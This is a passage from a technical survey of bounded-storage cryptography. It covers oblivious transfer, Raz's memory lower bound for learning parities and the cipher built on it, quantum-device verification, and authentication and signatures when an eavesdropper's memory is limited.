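The protocol by Cachin and colleagues requires Alice and Bob each to store about $k^{2/3}$ bits of a $k$-bit stream, and a cheating Bob succeeds with probability up to about $k^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, for a stream of $10^{15}$ bits each party stores 1.25 gigabytes and a cheating Bob has up to one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. The parties can make this probability much smaller by repeating the protocol.

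Ding reduced the storage to $2\sqrt{sk}$ bits per stream, where $s$ is the number of positions in each set. The chance of cheating falls exponentially with $s$, without any repetition. With 1,000 positions per set, Alice and Bob each store 250 megabytes from each stream of $10^{15}$ bits. But his protocol needs two streams, one after the other. The interactive hashing is also slow, because the code for a set of 1,000 positions takes about 22,000 bits, so Alice must ask about 22,000 questions, waiting for each answer before asking the next.

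Both protocols transfer only one bit per run. They also fail about half the time even when both parties are honest, because the second string the hashing produces may not encode any set.

Ding and colleagues removed these drawbacks with a protocol that uses one stream followed by five messages. It can transfer long messages, and it rarely fails because nearly every string is the code of some set. The honest parties need only slightly more than $\sqrt{m}$ bits of memory against a cheating Bob with $m$ bits.

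The main improvement is a form of interactive hashing that takes four messages instead of thousands of questions. Alice sends a randomly chosen rule for rearranging all the possible strings. Bob applies it to his string and sends back the first part of the result. Alice then sends a function that pairs up the remaining candidates, and Bob names the pair that contains his string.

In the example with $2^{40}$ strings, Bob's first reply would have 17 bits and leave 8.4 million candidates. On average, 76 of these would help him cheat. The proof shows that he is very unlikely to find a reply that leaves more than three times as many helpful strings. Even with three times as many, the chance that Alice's function would pair two of them is about 0.3 percent.

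Any oblivious transfer protocol also gives key agreement, so the quadratic bound on key agreement applies here too, and the square root is essentially the limit for protocols with one long stream. To agree on a key, Alice offers two random keys and Bob takes the first. The conversation doesn't depend on Bob's choice, so if Eve could work out the first key from it, a Bob who had taken the second key could use her method to get both, which oblivious transfer is meant to prevent.

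### Transfers that succeed half the time

Dodis and colleagues get past the quadratic bound, as they did for key agreement, by using many streams. In the simplest version of their protocol, each party remembers one position:

1. Alice sends a random stream of about $m \log_2 m$ bits. She saves the bit at one random position, and Bob saves the bit at another.
2. They run interactive hashing on Bob's position, which leaves Alice with two candidates.
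3. If her own position is not one of them, they start again with a new stream.
4. If it is, she announces her position and keeps her bit. Bob has the same bit if the position is also his. Otherwise he has nothing.

Each candidate is equally likely to be Bob's, so he gets the bit half the time and Alice doesn't know whether he got it. Michael Rabin introduced this kind of oblivious transfer in 1981.

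The stream is much longer than $m$ bits, so even a cheating Bob can predict the bits at only a small fraction of positions. Interactive hashing makes it unlikely that both candidates are among these positions. Alice's position is equally likely to be either candidate, so nearly half the time she keeps a bit that Bob can't reliably predict. In the formal proof, he can reliably predict at most 55 percent of the bits she keeps, on average.

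If Alice and Bob have more memory, they can save many positions and run the hashing on all of Bob's positions at once, with the same questions. But two of his positions may be each other's partners, and their pair then appears twice in Alice's list. The number of different candidates, and so her chance of finding a match, would depend on how the hashing went. Alice avoids this by keeping exactly half the list, made up of one copy of every duplicated pair and a random half of the others. If Bob has 1,000 positions, she always compares her own positions with 1,000 different candidates.

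### From 30 half-transfers to a choice between two messages

Dodis and colleagues turn these transfers into a choice between two messages using a variant of a method that Claude Crépeau published in 1987. Suppose that after 30 successful runs, Alice has 30 bits and Bob has 15 of them.

1. Bob picks 10 of the runs in which he got the bit. From the other 20 runs, he picks 10 at random.
2. He sends Alice the two sets. He labels the first one 0 if he wants message 0, and 1 if he wants message 1.
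3. Alice applies an extractor to her 10 bits in each set and uses the results to mask the two messages.
4. Bob removes the mask from the message he wants.

Alice doesn't know which bits Bob has, so both sets look random to her. A cheating Bob would try to know as many bits as possible in both. But the two sets have 20 places and he knows only 15 bits, so at least 5 places contain bits that he doesn't know. He does best by splitting the known bits 8 and 7, which leaves 2 unknown bits in one set and 3 in the other. However he divides them, one of the sets contains at least 3 unknown bits. (Dodis and colleagues' informal outline puts this number at about 5, which is the total for both sets, but their formal proof uses the correct count.)

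Thirty runs are too few in practice. With probability 4.9 percent, Bob gets 20 or more bits, which is enough to fill both sets and read both messages. With probability 2.1 percent, he gets fewer than 10 and can't fill even one set. With 3,000 runs and two sets of 1,000, the probability that he can fill both is less than $10^{-72}$.

The unknown bits must also have enough min-entropy for the extractor. A 128-bit mask requires 328 bits of it, as in key agreement. If Bob knows exactly half the bits and nothing about the rest, Alice and Bob need about 4,000 runs. For longer messages, they use the short masks as keys to derive longer masks from one last stream.

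### What the protocol costs

If each honest party has $n$ bits of memory and the error is $2^{-\lambda}$, the protocol takes about $m/n^2$ rounds (but at least one), multiplied by factors polynomial in $\lambda$ and $\log m$. The communication in bits is about $m$ times the number of rounds. The lower bounds from the previous section also apply here, so some growth in both is unavoidable.

These extra factors are large. Suppose Bob can store $10^{18}$ bits. A single stream of $m \log_2 m$ bits would take 19 years to send at 100 gigabits per second. The formal proof uses $m (\log_2 m)^3$ bits, which would take nearly 70,000 years, and the parties need thousands of successful runs. The result is important because it proves what is possible, but the protocol with one stream and five messages would be a much better starting point for an actual system.

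### Only the receiver needs limited memory

In all of these protocols, only Bob's memory has to be limited. What he sends looks the same to Alice whichever message he wants, so she would learn nothing about his choice even if she recorded every stream and had unlimited computing power. In Dodis and colleagues' protocol, the limit on Bob applies to what he keeps from each stream, so the message he didn't choose stays secret even if he buys more storage after the last stream has ended.

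Sometimes Alice's memory is easier to bound than Bob's, for instance if she has a small device and he runs a data center. The parties can then reverse roles. Suppose Alice's messages are single bits, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and Bob's choice is $c$. Bob picks a random bit $r$ and acts as the sender, with the messages $r$ and $r \oplus c$. Alice takes the first if $x_0 = x_1$ and the second if they differ. She XORs what she receives with $x_0$ and sends him the result, which he XORs with $r$ to get $x_c$. Alice learns nothing about $c$, because she has received only one of his two messages and each looks random on its own. If she had enough memory to get both, she could XOR them to find $c$.

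The basic protocols also assume that both parties receive identical copies of the stream. Dowsley and colleagues allow the copies to differ, even if a cheating party chooses where. If Bob can store half of a perfectly random stream, their oblivious transfer protocol tolerates differences in up to about 5.5 percent of the positions. Reaching that limit requires an error-correcting code that nobody knows how to decode efficiently, and the tolerance is lower with a practical code.

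### Simulation and zero-knowledge proofs

Oblivious transfer is usually one step in a larger protocol, so a definition of security has to ensure that it remains safe there. Cryptographers do this by comparing the protocol with the trusted clerk. They look for a simulator, a procedure that gets one message from the clerk and, without knowing the other, produces a conversation that Bob can't distinguish from a real one. If a simulator exists, Bob learns nothing from the real conversation beyond the message he was entitled to.

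The simulator has to work out which message a cheating Bob is trying to learn, and this depends on which bits he knows. For the protocol by Ding and colleagues, the only known way is to analyze everything he might have stored, which can take exponential time. Dodis and colleagues found an efficient simulator that repeatedly returns Bob to the same state, runs the interactive hashing with new questions each time, and counts how often each position comes up as Alice's. Bob knows the bits at only a few positions, so to cheat he has to steer the hashing toward them, which makes them come up unusually often.

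The simulator's efficiency matters even though Bob may have unlimited computing power. In a zero-knowledge proof, Alice convinces Bob that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, she might prove that she has solved a hard Sudoku without revealing the solution. A simulator with unlimited time could solve the puzzle itself, so its existence would not show that the proof keeps the solution secret. An inefficient simulator guarantees only that Bob can't tell which of several solutions Alice used. A Sudoku has only one solution, so Alice would meet that standard even if she sent it to Bob.

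When simulation is efficient, the zero-knowledge proof is a special case of joint computation in which Alice enters her solution and Bob learns only whether it is correct. Dodis and colleagues say theirs is the first such proof in the bounded storage model with an efficient simulator and an arbitrarily large gap between $m$ and $n$. Work from the early 1990s achieved only the weaker guarantee.

The general theorem covers any number of parties, and the adversary may control any number of them. Each honest party needs memory for the intermediate results of the computation, plus an amount that grows only with the logarithm of $m$. The parties carry out the transfers one after another, so a long computation needs many streams even if each transfer needs only one.

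### Quitting early and lying

None of these protocols can force a party to finish. In a joint computation, one party has to send the last message and may already have the result by then. In the dating example, Bob can read the answer and disappear without telling Alice. Ding and colleagues use a definition of interactive hashing that does not cover parties who quit early. They argue that this omission is harmless in their protocol because Alice hasn't yet used her messages at that stage.

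Bob can also get extra chances by quitting. In the version with 30 runs, before Alice masks her messages, he knows how many bits he has. If he has fewer than 20, he can pretend that his connection failed and ask to start over. If Alice agrees every time, he can read both messages after about 20 attempts on average. Alice therefore has to choose an error probability so small that no realistic number of attempts would help him.

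Even a party who follows every step of the protocol can lie about their own input. In the dating example, Bob can answer yes just to learn Alice's answer, and the trusted clerk could not have prevented that either.

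## Encryption from the memory needed to learn a hidden parity

In every cipher described so far, Alice and Bob need a stream longer than Eve's memory to send even one bit. Raz described a cipher with much shorter ciphertexts in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016). Eve can store many of them, but not enough to work out the key. The cipher's security rests on a theorem about how much memory it takes to learn a secret from random clues.

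### The learning task

Let $s$ be a secret string of $n$ random bits. For another $n$-bit string $a$, the parity $a \cdot s$ is the XOR of the bits of $s$ at the positions where $a$ has a 1. A learner receives a stream of examples, each a fresh random string $a$ together with the parity $a \cdot s$, and has to find $s$.

Here are three examples for $n = 3$:

| $a$ | $a \cdot s$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|
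| 110 | 1 | $s_1 \oplus s_2 = 1$ |
| 011 | 1 | $s_2 \oplus s_3 = 1$ |
| 111 | 0 | $s_1 \oplus s_2 \oplus s_3 = 0$ |

XORing the equations for 110 and 111 gives $s_3 = 1$. The equation for 011 then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the equation for 110 gives $s_1 = 1$, so the secret is 101. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs $n$ equations, none of which follows from the others. The learner needs fewer than $n+2$ random examples on average to get them. But it has to store $n$ equations of $n+1$ bits each, which is 12 bits here and about $n^2$ bits in general.

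A more careful learner can use only about $n^2/4$ bits. After $j$ steps, it XORs its equations together until each contains exactly one of the unknowns $s_1, \dots, s_j$. It doesn't need to store which one, so each equation takes only $n - j$ bits plus the parity. The total is largest halfway through, when $n/2$ equations take about $n/2$ bits each. The learner skips about half the examples because they can't be put in this form.

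With only slightly more than $n$ bits of memory, a learner can still test one candidate for $s$ at a time. A wrong candidate fails each new example with probability one half. But there are $2^n$ candidates, so this takes an exponential number of examples.

### Raz's theorem

Raz proved that no method does much better than these. For any constant $c < 1/20$ there is a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that a learner with at most $cn^2$ bits of memory, who sees at most $2^{\alpha n}$ examples, finds $s$ with probability at most

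$$O(2^{-\alpha n}).$$

The learner has unlimited computing power. Before this theorem, nobody had proved a non-trivial lower bound on the number of examples needed for any learning problem, even for a learner whose memory could hold only one example.

Raz usually states the result for $c = 1/25$, so the memory limit is $n^2/25$ bits. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) gives the matching number of examples as $2^{n/25}$, but Raz's published proof covers only about $2^{n/60}$, because it requires $c + \tfrac35\alpha < \tfrac1{20}$. A guarantee that lasts for $2^{100}$ examples therefore requires a secret of about 6,000 bits.

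Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager had conjectured that a learner needs either $n^2/4$ bits or $2^{n/4}$ examples. Raz confirmed the idea but pointed out that these constants are too high. With somewhat more than $2^{n/4}$ examples, a learner can wait for strings that end in $n/4$ zeros. These give equations in only three quarters of the unknowns, and solving them takes $(3n/4)^2/4$, or about $0.14n^2$ bits. The threshold for a learner with few examples lies between $n^2/20$ and $n^2/4$.

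### Why a small memory isn't enough

Raz represents the learner by a branching program, a layered graph of the learner's possible memory states. Each layer represents a moment in time and has one point for each possible state, so $m$ bits of memory give $2^m$ points per layer. From each point, one arrow for each possible example leads to the learner's next state. The graph doesn't depend on how hard the next state is to compute, so a bound for all such graphs also holds for learners with unlimited computing power.

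A learner with $n = 100$ that stores only equations must, at some time before it finds $s$, store exactly 20 independent equations. At a point on the map where it does, XORing these equations in every possible way gives the parities of $2^{20}$ strings, which are the targets for that point.

Until then, the learner also knows the parities of at most $2^{20}$ strings at any time. A new example brings it closer to the chosen point only if XORing the new string with one whose parity it already knows gives a target. At most $2^{40}$ of the $2^{100}$ strings are useful in this way, so the chance of getting one is at most $2^{-60}$. The learner needs 20 useful examples, and the chance that 20 given examples are all useful is at most $2^{-1200}$. A more careful count lowers this bound to $2^{-1390}$.

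If the stream has 1,024 examples, there are fewer than $2^{200}$ ways to place the lucky ones. With 1,000 bits of memory, the map has about $2^{1010}$ points. The chance of reaching any point with 20 known equations is therefore below

$$2^{1010} \cdot 2^{200} \cdot 2^{-1390} = 2^{-180}.$$

For large $n$, the same count shows that the learner has probability at most about $2^{-0.14n^2}$ of reaching any given point where it knows $n/5$ equations. Since each layer has $2^m$ points, the learner needs at least about $0.14n^2$ bits of memory to have a realistic chance of reaching one such point.

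The hard part is a learner that stores something other than equations. Raz proved that each point on its map can be split into at most about $2^{0.09n^2}$ new points. At each of these, the learner knows certain equations, and all secrets that satisfy them are almost equally likely. The larger map uses up $0.09n^2$ of the $0.14n^2$ bits, which leaves $0.05n^2$, or $n^2/20$. A learner with less memory than this almost never gets to $n/5$ equations, so at least $2^{4n/5}$ secrets remain about equally likely. $\blacksquare$

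The argument depends on the learner receiving each example only once. The learner can always get a new example that is just as useful, but it can't see an old one again unless it has stored it. In most research on time-memory tradeoffs, by contrast, an algorithm can reread its input at any time, and the input doesn't count as memory. Raz notes that the lower bounds on time in that setting are less than quadratic.

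### The cipher

Alice and Bob share the secret string $s$ as their key. To send one message bit:

1. Alice generates a fresh random string $a$ of $n$ bits and sends it to Bob.
2. Both compute $a \cdot s$ as the string goes by, with one extra bit of memory for the running total.
3. Alice XORs the message bit with $a \cdot s$ and sends the result.
4. Bob XORs it with $a \cdot s$ again to recover the message bit.

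With the key 101 and the random string 110, the parity is 1. If the message bit is 0, Alice sends 110 followed by 1.

If Eve knows every earlier message, she can XOR each message bit with its ciphertext to get the parity $a \cdot s$, which gives her the same examples as the learner. With less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory, she can't find the key unless Alice and Bob have used it exponentially many times. She can't predict the next parity either, even after seeing the next $a$. The parity works as a randomness extractor, so it looks random to anyone for whom $s$ is unpredictable enough.

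The ciphertext can't be much shorter than this. Dodis and colleagues note that if Eve could store ciphertexts for more than $n$ message bits, Shannon's theorem would apply to them, and an $n$-bit key would be too short. Each message bit therefore needs at least about $m/n$ bits of ciphertext. If Eve has $n^2/25$ bits of memory, this minimum is about $n/25$ bits, while Raz's cipher uses $n + 1$.

### Short messages and a long key

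Suppose Eve can store $10^{18}$ bits, or 125 petabytes. The table compares Raz's cipher with the extractor-based ciphers.

| | Extractor-based ciphers | Raz's cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Hundreds or thousands of bits | $5 \cdot 10^9$ bits (625 megabytes) |
| Bits sent for a one-bit message | More than $10^{18}$ | $5 \cdot 10^9$ |
| Time for one bit at 100 gigabits per second | More than 115 days | 0.05 seconds |
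| Bits sent for a one-gigabyte message | More than $10^{18}$ | $4 \cdot 10^{19}$ |
| Number of uses of one key | Exponential | Exponential |
| Eve's scratch memory while she listens | Unlimited | Counts toward the limit |
| If Eve learns the key later | Earlier messages stay secret | She can read every ciphertext she has kept |

Raz's cipher is better for short messages, but Raz says the advantage disappears once a single message has $n$ bits or more. With the constant 25, the cipher already sends more than $m$ bits when a message is longer than $n/25$ bits, which is 25 megabytes in the example.

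The long key is a more serious drawback. Alice and Bob could use their 625-megabyte key as a one-time pad instead. At 100 gigabits per second, Raz's cipher carries 20 message bits per second, so it would take eight years to send more than the pad could have protected. The cipher is more practical if Eve has less memory. If she has $10^{12}$ bits (125 gigabytes), the key takes up 625 kilobytes, the rate rises to 20,000 message bits per second, and the cipher sends more than the one-time pad could have protected after about four minutes.

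The gap in memory is also only quadratic, whereas with an extractor-based cipher Eve's memory can be exponentially larger than Alice's and Bob's.

### Why the memory limit must never lapse

A ciphertext for one bit has $n + 1$ bits, so Eve can easily keep it. If the key leaks years later, she computes $a \cdot s$ and reads the message. Raz's cipher therefore doesn't have everlasting security.

A temporary increase in Eve's memory can be just as damaging. The Eve with 125 gigabytes could rent another 660 gigabytes for about eight minutes while Alice and Bob are using the cipher at full speed. She would then have room for the memory-saving form of Gaussian elimination, and the ten million examples that pass in that time would be enough to find the key. The key takes only 625 kilobytes, so she could give back the extra memory and still read all new messages and any old ciphertexts she has kept.

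### Other secrets that are hard to learn

Gillat Kol, Raz and Avishay Tal showed that the key can consist mostly of zeros. Let $w$ be the number of ones. According to *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, if $w$ grows faster than $\log n / \log\log n$, a learner still needs either memory that grows faster than $n$ or more than any polynomial number of examples. Alice and Bob can then store the key as a list of $w$ positions and XOR only $w$ bits of each random string. Aumann and Rabin's cipher also XORs only the bits at a list of positions, but each of its strings has to be longer than Eve's memory.

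In 2017 Raz extended the result from parities to any learning problem that meets a general condition. A table represents the problem, with a row for each possible example and a column for each possible secret. Each entry is the answer, written as $+1$ or $-1$. The condition limits the table's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the table can lengthen a vector. For parities this factor is $2^{n/2}$, the smallest possible for a square table of that size.

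Sumegha Garg, Raz and Tal gave a condition that is easier to picture. Liu, Raz and Zhan (2023) restate it in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning with Classical-Quantum Hybrid Memory*, roughly as follows. If $+1$ and $-1$ are balanced to within $2^{-r}$ in every block of the table that contains at least a fraction $2^{-p}$ of the rows and $2^{-q}$ of the columns, a learner needs on the order of $pq$ bits of memory or $2^{\Omega(r)}$ examples. For parities, $p$, $q$ and $r$ can all be $n/4$, which gives Raz's quadratic bound again with a different constant.

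The proof again counts lucky examples. It fixes a point on the map and measures how much the learner's current beliefs about the secret overlap with the beliefs it would hold at that point. Nearly every example rules out half of each set of beliefs, which leaves the overlap about the same. An example splits them unevenly with exponentially small probability, and can then double the overlap. The learner needs a number of doublings proportional to $n$, so its chance of reaching the point is again $2^{-\Omega(n^2)}$.

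Garg, Raz and Tal also proved that a learner who sees the same stream twice, as Eve would if Alice repeated a transmission, needs at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ examples if it has much less than $n^{1.5}$ bits of memory. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) notes that nobody knew of an efficient two-pass method using much less than $n^2$ bits, and proves that the quadratic memory requirement holds for any constant number of passes.

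Researchers have found similar tradeoffs between memory and the number of examples for problems outside cryptography. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) lists linear regression, principal component analysis and online prediction with expert advice among these problems.

### Key agreement and commitment from parities

Raz's cipher requires a shared key, but the same theorem also helps strangers. Guan and Zhandry (2019), in *Simple Schemes in the Bounded Storage Model*, used it to build key agreement, bit commitment and oblivious transfer. A simple key agreement protocol based on parities works like this:

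1. Alice picks a secret $s$ and streams $2n$ examples to Bob.
2. Bob tosses a coin for each example. He XORs together the strings for which it comes up heads, and does the same with their parities.
3. He sends Alice the combined string and keeps the combined parity as the shared bit.
4. Alice computes the parity of the combined string with $s$ and gets the same bit.

In the example with $n = 3$, suppose Bob's coin flips select 110 and 111. The combined string is 001 and the combined parity is $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. Alice computes the same parity, $001 \cdot 101 = 1$. Eve hears 001, but it looks random to her, and predicting its parity is as hard as breaking the cipher.

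Bob needs only $n + 1$ bits for his running totals. The two parties always end up with the same bit, whereas in Cachin and Maurer's protocol they may have too few positions in common. Alice can erase $s$ as soon as they finish, which leaves no key to leak. But the stream has $2n^2$ bits, fifty times Eve's memory, while the stream in Cachin and Maurer's protocol only needs to be about twice her memory.

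Bit commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice fixes a bit that she can't change afterwards and that Bob can't read until she opens it. To build this from parities, suppose a source that neither party controls supplies the random strings, and Alice announces their parities with her secret $s$. Bob keeps 30 random combinations of these examples. Alice then encrypts her bit with $s$, and later opens the commitment by revealing $s$. If she reveals a different secret, each of Bob's combinations detects the change with probability one half, so she succeeds less than once in a billion attempts. Bob can't read the bit early unless he has enough memory to learn $s$.

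Guan and Zhandry's protocols need fewer rounds than earlier ones and are less likely to fail when the parties are honest. Dodis and colleagues point out that their oblivious transfer meets only the weaker definition of security, which does not require an efficient simulator. Liu and colleagues mention that parity learning can also be used for message authentication and for joint computation among parties who follow the instructions.

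### Learners with quantum memory

Raz's theorem applies to a learner whose memory stores ordinary bits. A quantum memory of $q$ qubits can take about $2^q$ bits to simulate, so for a secret of a million bits the theorem only rules out learning with up to about 40 qubits. A slightly larger quantum memory might have made learning the secret easy. This was a concern because some bounded-storage protocols that are secure against ordinary memory fail against an exponentially smaller quantum memory.

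Liu and colleagues proved that parity learning doesn't have this weakness. For some constant $c > 0$, a learner with $cn^2$ bits of ordinary memory and $cn$ qubits still needs an exponential number of examples to find even a single bit of the secret. The limit on qubits doesn't make this result trivial, because the learner has more than enough ordinary memory to store the $n$-bit secret.

The result also applies to the protocols built on parity learning. In these protocols Alice and Bob send only ordinary bits, whereas all earlier protocols secure against limited quantum memory required them to send quantum states. It is still unknown whether a learner with a larger constant times $n$ qubits could succeed.

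### Testing whether a device is quantum

Malavolta and Mour (2025), in *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally*, use Raz's theorem to test whether a device is a quantum computer. Other tests give the device a task, such as factoring a large number, and assume that ordinary computers can't do it. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if the device's memory is unlimited, because a test that works in that case implies that computationally hard problems exist. Malavolta and Mour instead assume that the device's memory is limited.

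The verifier is an ordinary computer with a secret $s$ of $n$ bits. The device starts with $n+1$ qubits in an equal superposition of all strings $x$ of that length.

1. The verifier sends $2n$ examples, each written as a single string of $n + 1$ bits: $a$ followed by $a \cdot s$. The device measures the parity of each with $x$ and reports the result. Each new measurement halves the number of strings in the superposition, until two are left.
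2. The verifier sends another string $r$. The device copies the parity $r \cdot x$ into an extra qubit, measures the other qubits in a way that doesn't reveal $x$, and reports the outcome.
3. The verifier picks one of two angles at random. The device measures the extra qubit at that angle and reports a bit, which the verifier compares with the likelier answer.

In the example with $s = 101$, the device begins with 16 strings. If it reports 0 for each of the three examples, only 0000 and 1011 remain. Whatever it reports, the XOR of the two remaining strings is $s$ followed by a 1. A device that could produce both strings could therefore find $s$, so Raz's theorem implies that an ordinary device with too little memory can't produce both.

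The correct answers for the two angles in the last step are the same if the two strings have the same parity with $r$, and opposite otherwise. In either case, an honest quantum device gives the correct answer with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, about 85 percent.

An ordinary device could work out its answers for both angles in advance. If the two answers are the same, the device is at best right every time in one case and half the time in the other, which is 75 percent on average. Opposite answers do no better. To beat 75 percent, the device would have to tell the two cases apart, and a device that could do this reliably enough could be used to find $s$.

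The verifier doesn't have to store the examples either. Half the time, it makes $r$ by XORing a random selection of them, as Bob does in the key agreement protocol. XORing the same selection of the device's reports then gives the correct answer.

An honest device needs $n + 2$ qubits, and the proof rules out cheating by any ordinary device with less than $n^2/20$ bits of memory. This makes the test hard to use in practice. With 1,002 qubits, it rules out only devices with less than about 6 kilobytes of memory. Ruling out a device with 6 gigabytes, less than many phones have, would require an honest device with about a million qubits.

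Malavolta and Mour's other protocol needs far fewer qubits. It adapts Dodis and colleagues' oblivious transfer, with the device in the role of Bob. The device holds a superposition of all positions in a long stream and their bits, instead of saving the bit at one position. For ten billion positions, this takes about 35 qubits. Interactive hashing then reduces the superposition to two positions. The verifier has saved the bits at two random positions of its own, and if these are not the same two, the parties must start again with a new stream. With ten billion positions, the two pairs match about once in $5 \cdot 10^{19}$ streams, so this protocol too is mainly a proof of what is possible.

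## Authentication, and messages that cannot be kept

The key agreement protocols described earlier, including the one by Dodis and colleagues, assume that Eve can hear every message but cannot change any. If Eve can change messages, she can agree on one key with Alice while posing as Bob, and on another with Bob while posing as Alice. She can then read everything they send and re-encrypt it before passing it on. To prevent this, Alice and Bob need a way to recognize each other's messages.

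A limit on Eve's memory makes this possible without any hardness assumption. It also allows a ciphertext or signature to become useless once its transmission has ended, which ordinary cryptography can't achieve.

### Authenticating with a shared key

To authenticate one message, Alice and Bob can share two secret numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculate modulo a prime such as 101. Alice sends the message $x$ with the tag $ax + b$. If $a = 17$, $b = 40$ and the message is 5, the tag is 24, the remainder when 125 is divided by 101. To change the message to 6, Eve has to add $a$ to the tag, but the tag she saw is consistent with every possible $a$, so she has a 1 in 101 chance of success. If Alice tags a second message with the same key, Eve can solve for both numbers. Any method has a similar problem against an Eve without limits, because the key must grow with the number of messages.

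Ding and Rabin avoided this by extracting a fresh one-time key from a new broadcast for each message. This method is safe in the traditional version of the model, where everyone receives the same broadcast. If Alice has to send the stream herself, Eve can replace it with zeros. An extractor that XORs selected bits then outputs only zeros, whichever positions it reads. Eve therefore knows Bob's one-time key and can forge any message.

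Dodis, Quach and Wichs (2022), in *Authentication in the Bounded Storage Model*, constructed an unconditionally secure method for the streaming version. The shared key consists of a one-time authentication key and an extractor seed. To authenticate a message:

1. Alice streams a random string longer than Eve's memory. As it goes by, she extracts a short pad from it and computes a one-time tag for the string and the message together.
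2. She XORs the tag with the pad and sends the result.
3. Bob extracts the pad from the string he receives, removes it, and checks the tag.

Both parties store only the key and some running totals. The pad hides each tag from Eve, so they can keep reusing the same one-time key.

The tag has to cover the random string as well as the message. Otherwise Eve could flip one bit of the string in each transmission and see whether Bob accepted. If he rejected, she would learn that the extractor reads that position. Once she had found all the positions, she could save just those bits and remove the pads.

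Eve's memory can be exponentially larger than Alice's and Bob's, and she may have unlimited scratch memory while the string is being sent. The drawback is the length of the transmission. If she can store a petabit, authenticating even a one-word message takes nearly three hours at 100 gigabits per second.

### Tags short enough to store

The same paper gives an unconditional authentication method whose tags fit in the honest parties' memory. It relies on Raz's theorem about learning a hidden parity. Alice and Bob store the secret key, and Bob uses it to check each tag. Eve can store many tags, but not enough to work out the key.

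Raz's theorem doesn't provide this directly because it covers parities of random strings, whereas an attacker may be able to choose which messages Alice authenticates. Dodis and colleagues adapted techniques that cryptographers had developed for a version of the parity problem with random errors. These techniques depend on the fact that the parity of a string with the XOR of two secrets is the XOR of its parities with each secret.

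The method is secure only if Eve's memory is at most about $n^2$, where $n$ is the honest parties' memory, and no method with such short tags can tolerate more. If Eve has less than an even chance of forging the next tag, then seeing that tag rules out, on average, at least half of the keys she still considers possible. An $n$-bit key has only $2^n$ possible values, so this can't happen much more than $n$ times. Each tag has at most $n$ bits, so she can store $n$ of them in $n^2$ bits of memory.

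### Signatures for anyone who was listening

Parties who share no key need at least one authentic message to start from. In ordinary public-key signatures, Alice publishes a short verification key that anyone can use to check what she signs. In the bounded storage model, the verification key is a stream longer than Eve's memory. Eve can hear this stream but not alter it, though she can alter anything sent afterward.

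1. Alice streams a long series of random blocks and saves some at random positions. Bob also saves blocks at random positions of his own.
2. Alice announces her positions along with an extractor seed for each, and turns every block she saved into a short key. Bob does the same for the blocks that he saved too.
3. To sign a message, Alice authenticates it with each of her keys, using the method with long tags. A single random string serves for all of them.
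4. Bob checks the tags for the keys he has, and accepts only if they are all correct.

If there are a million blocks and Alice and Bob each save 10,000, they have about 100 blocks in common. If Eve saved half of all the blocks, she has all 100 with probability about $2^{-100}$, and missing even one prevents her forgery. Bob never tells anyone which blocks he saved, so Alice can serve any number of verifiers without knowing who they are.

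The proof has to cover an Eve who stores functions of the blocks, and in that case the min-entropy of each block can understate how random the blocks are. Suppose we replace one of 1,000 random 100-bit blocks, chosen at random, with zeros. Each block now has a one in 1,000 chance of being all zeros, so its min-entropy is only about 10 bits, even though 999 of the blocks are perfectly random. Dodis and colleagues solve this problem by identifying the good blocks only after the whole series is known. They prove that if the series has enough min-entropy, many blocks are good, and that a block is hard to predict even for someone who knows that it is good.

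The signatures are unconditionally secure as long as Eve's memory is at most about $n^2$, and this limit is again optimal. With more memory, Eve can use the same sampling attack on the verification stream as on key agreement. She then makes up a signing key consistent with what she saved, and Bob accepts its signatures about as readily as Alice's. The many long rounds used in key agreement don't help here, because only Alice sends anything during the setup.

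The table compares the three methods for an Eve with $10^{12}$ bits (125 gigabytes) of memory and an error of $2^{-100}$. It gives only the main terms, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| | Long tags | Short tags | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Shared key | Shared key | Authentic stream of $10^{12}$ bits |
| Memory of each honest party | Hundreds of bits | 12.5 megabytes | 1.25 megabytes |
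| Length of each tag or signature | $10^{12}$ bits | $10^8$ bits | $10^{12}$ bits |
| Time at 100 gigabits per second | 10 seconds | 1 millisecond | 10 seconds |

The signatures can't use the short tags because those tags need long keys. Alice would have to store so many keys that she would need about as much memory as Eve.

A verifier who missed the opening stream can't check anything. Alice can't repeat the stream, because Eve now knows which blocks to save. Barhoush, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Simulation-Secure Quantum Functional Encryption*, add that an Eve with unlimited computing power can eventually break the scheme if she receives many verification keys one after another. All verifiers must therefore be listening when Alice announces her key.

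### Programs that run only while they stream past

With ordinary cryptography, anyone can copy a ciphertext or signature and use it later. Guan and Zhandry, in *Disappearing Cryptography in the Bounded Storage Model* (2021), asked what would become possible if the copy were too large to store. If the police forced someone to hand over her decryption key, she could claim that an old message had said anything, because nobody would still have the ciphertext. An attacker could not record a signed command to a simple device and replay it the next day. A software company could stream a program to subscribers, who could run it on their private data as it arrived but would have to pay to run it again.

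All of these rely on a tool called online obfuscation, which turns a program into a long scrambled stream. While the stream passes, a listener can run the program on inputs of their choice, but should learn little besides the outputs. Once the stream ends, they can't run the program on new inputs.

To encrypt a message for Bob, Alice streams a program that outputs the message only if someone enters Bob's secret key. To sign a message, she streams a program that takes any number and returns an ordinary signature on that number and the message. Bob enters a random number and checks the result. Eve can run the program too and save some of the signatures, but if she replays the message later, Bob will almost certainly pick a number she has no signature for.

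Guan and Zhandry proposed two ways to build such programs but could not prove either one secure. The first represents the program as a series of enormous matrices, scrambled by random factors that cancel out when the program runs. Running it takes only enough memory for one column, while storing even one matrix takes the square of that. The second sends a stream from which listeners can compute a stamp for any input they choose, followed by a conventionally scrambled program that accepts only stamped inputs. Nobody can stamp a new input after the initial stream ends.

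The encryption and signature schemes also need computational assumptions, so an adversary with unlimited computation could break them even if the scrambling worked. The matrix construction might turn out to need no such assumptions. The two authors also proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, the strongest kind of obfuscation remains impossible in this setting. That kind requires the scrambled program to be no more useful than its outputs alone.

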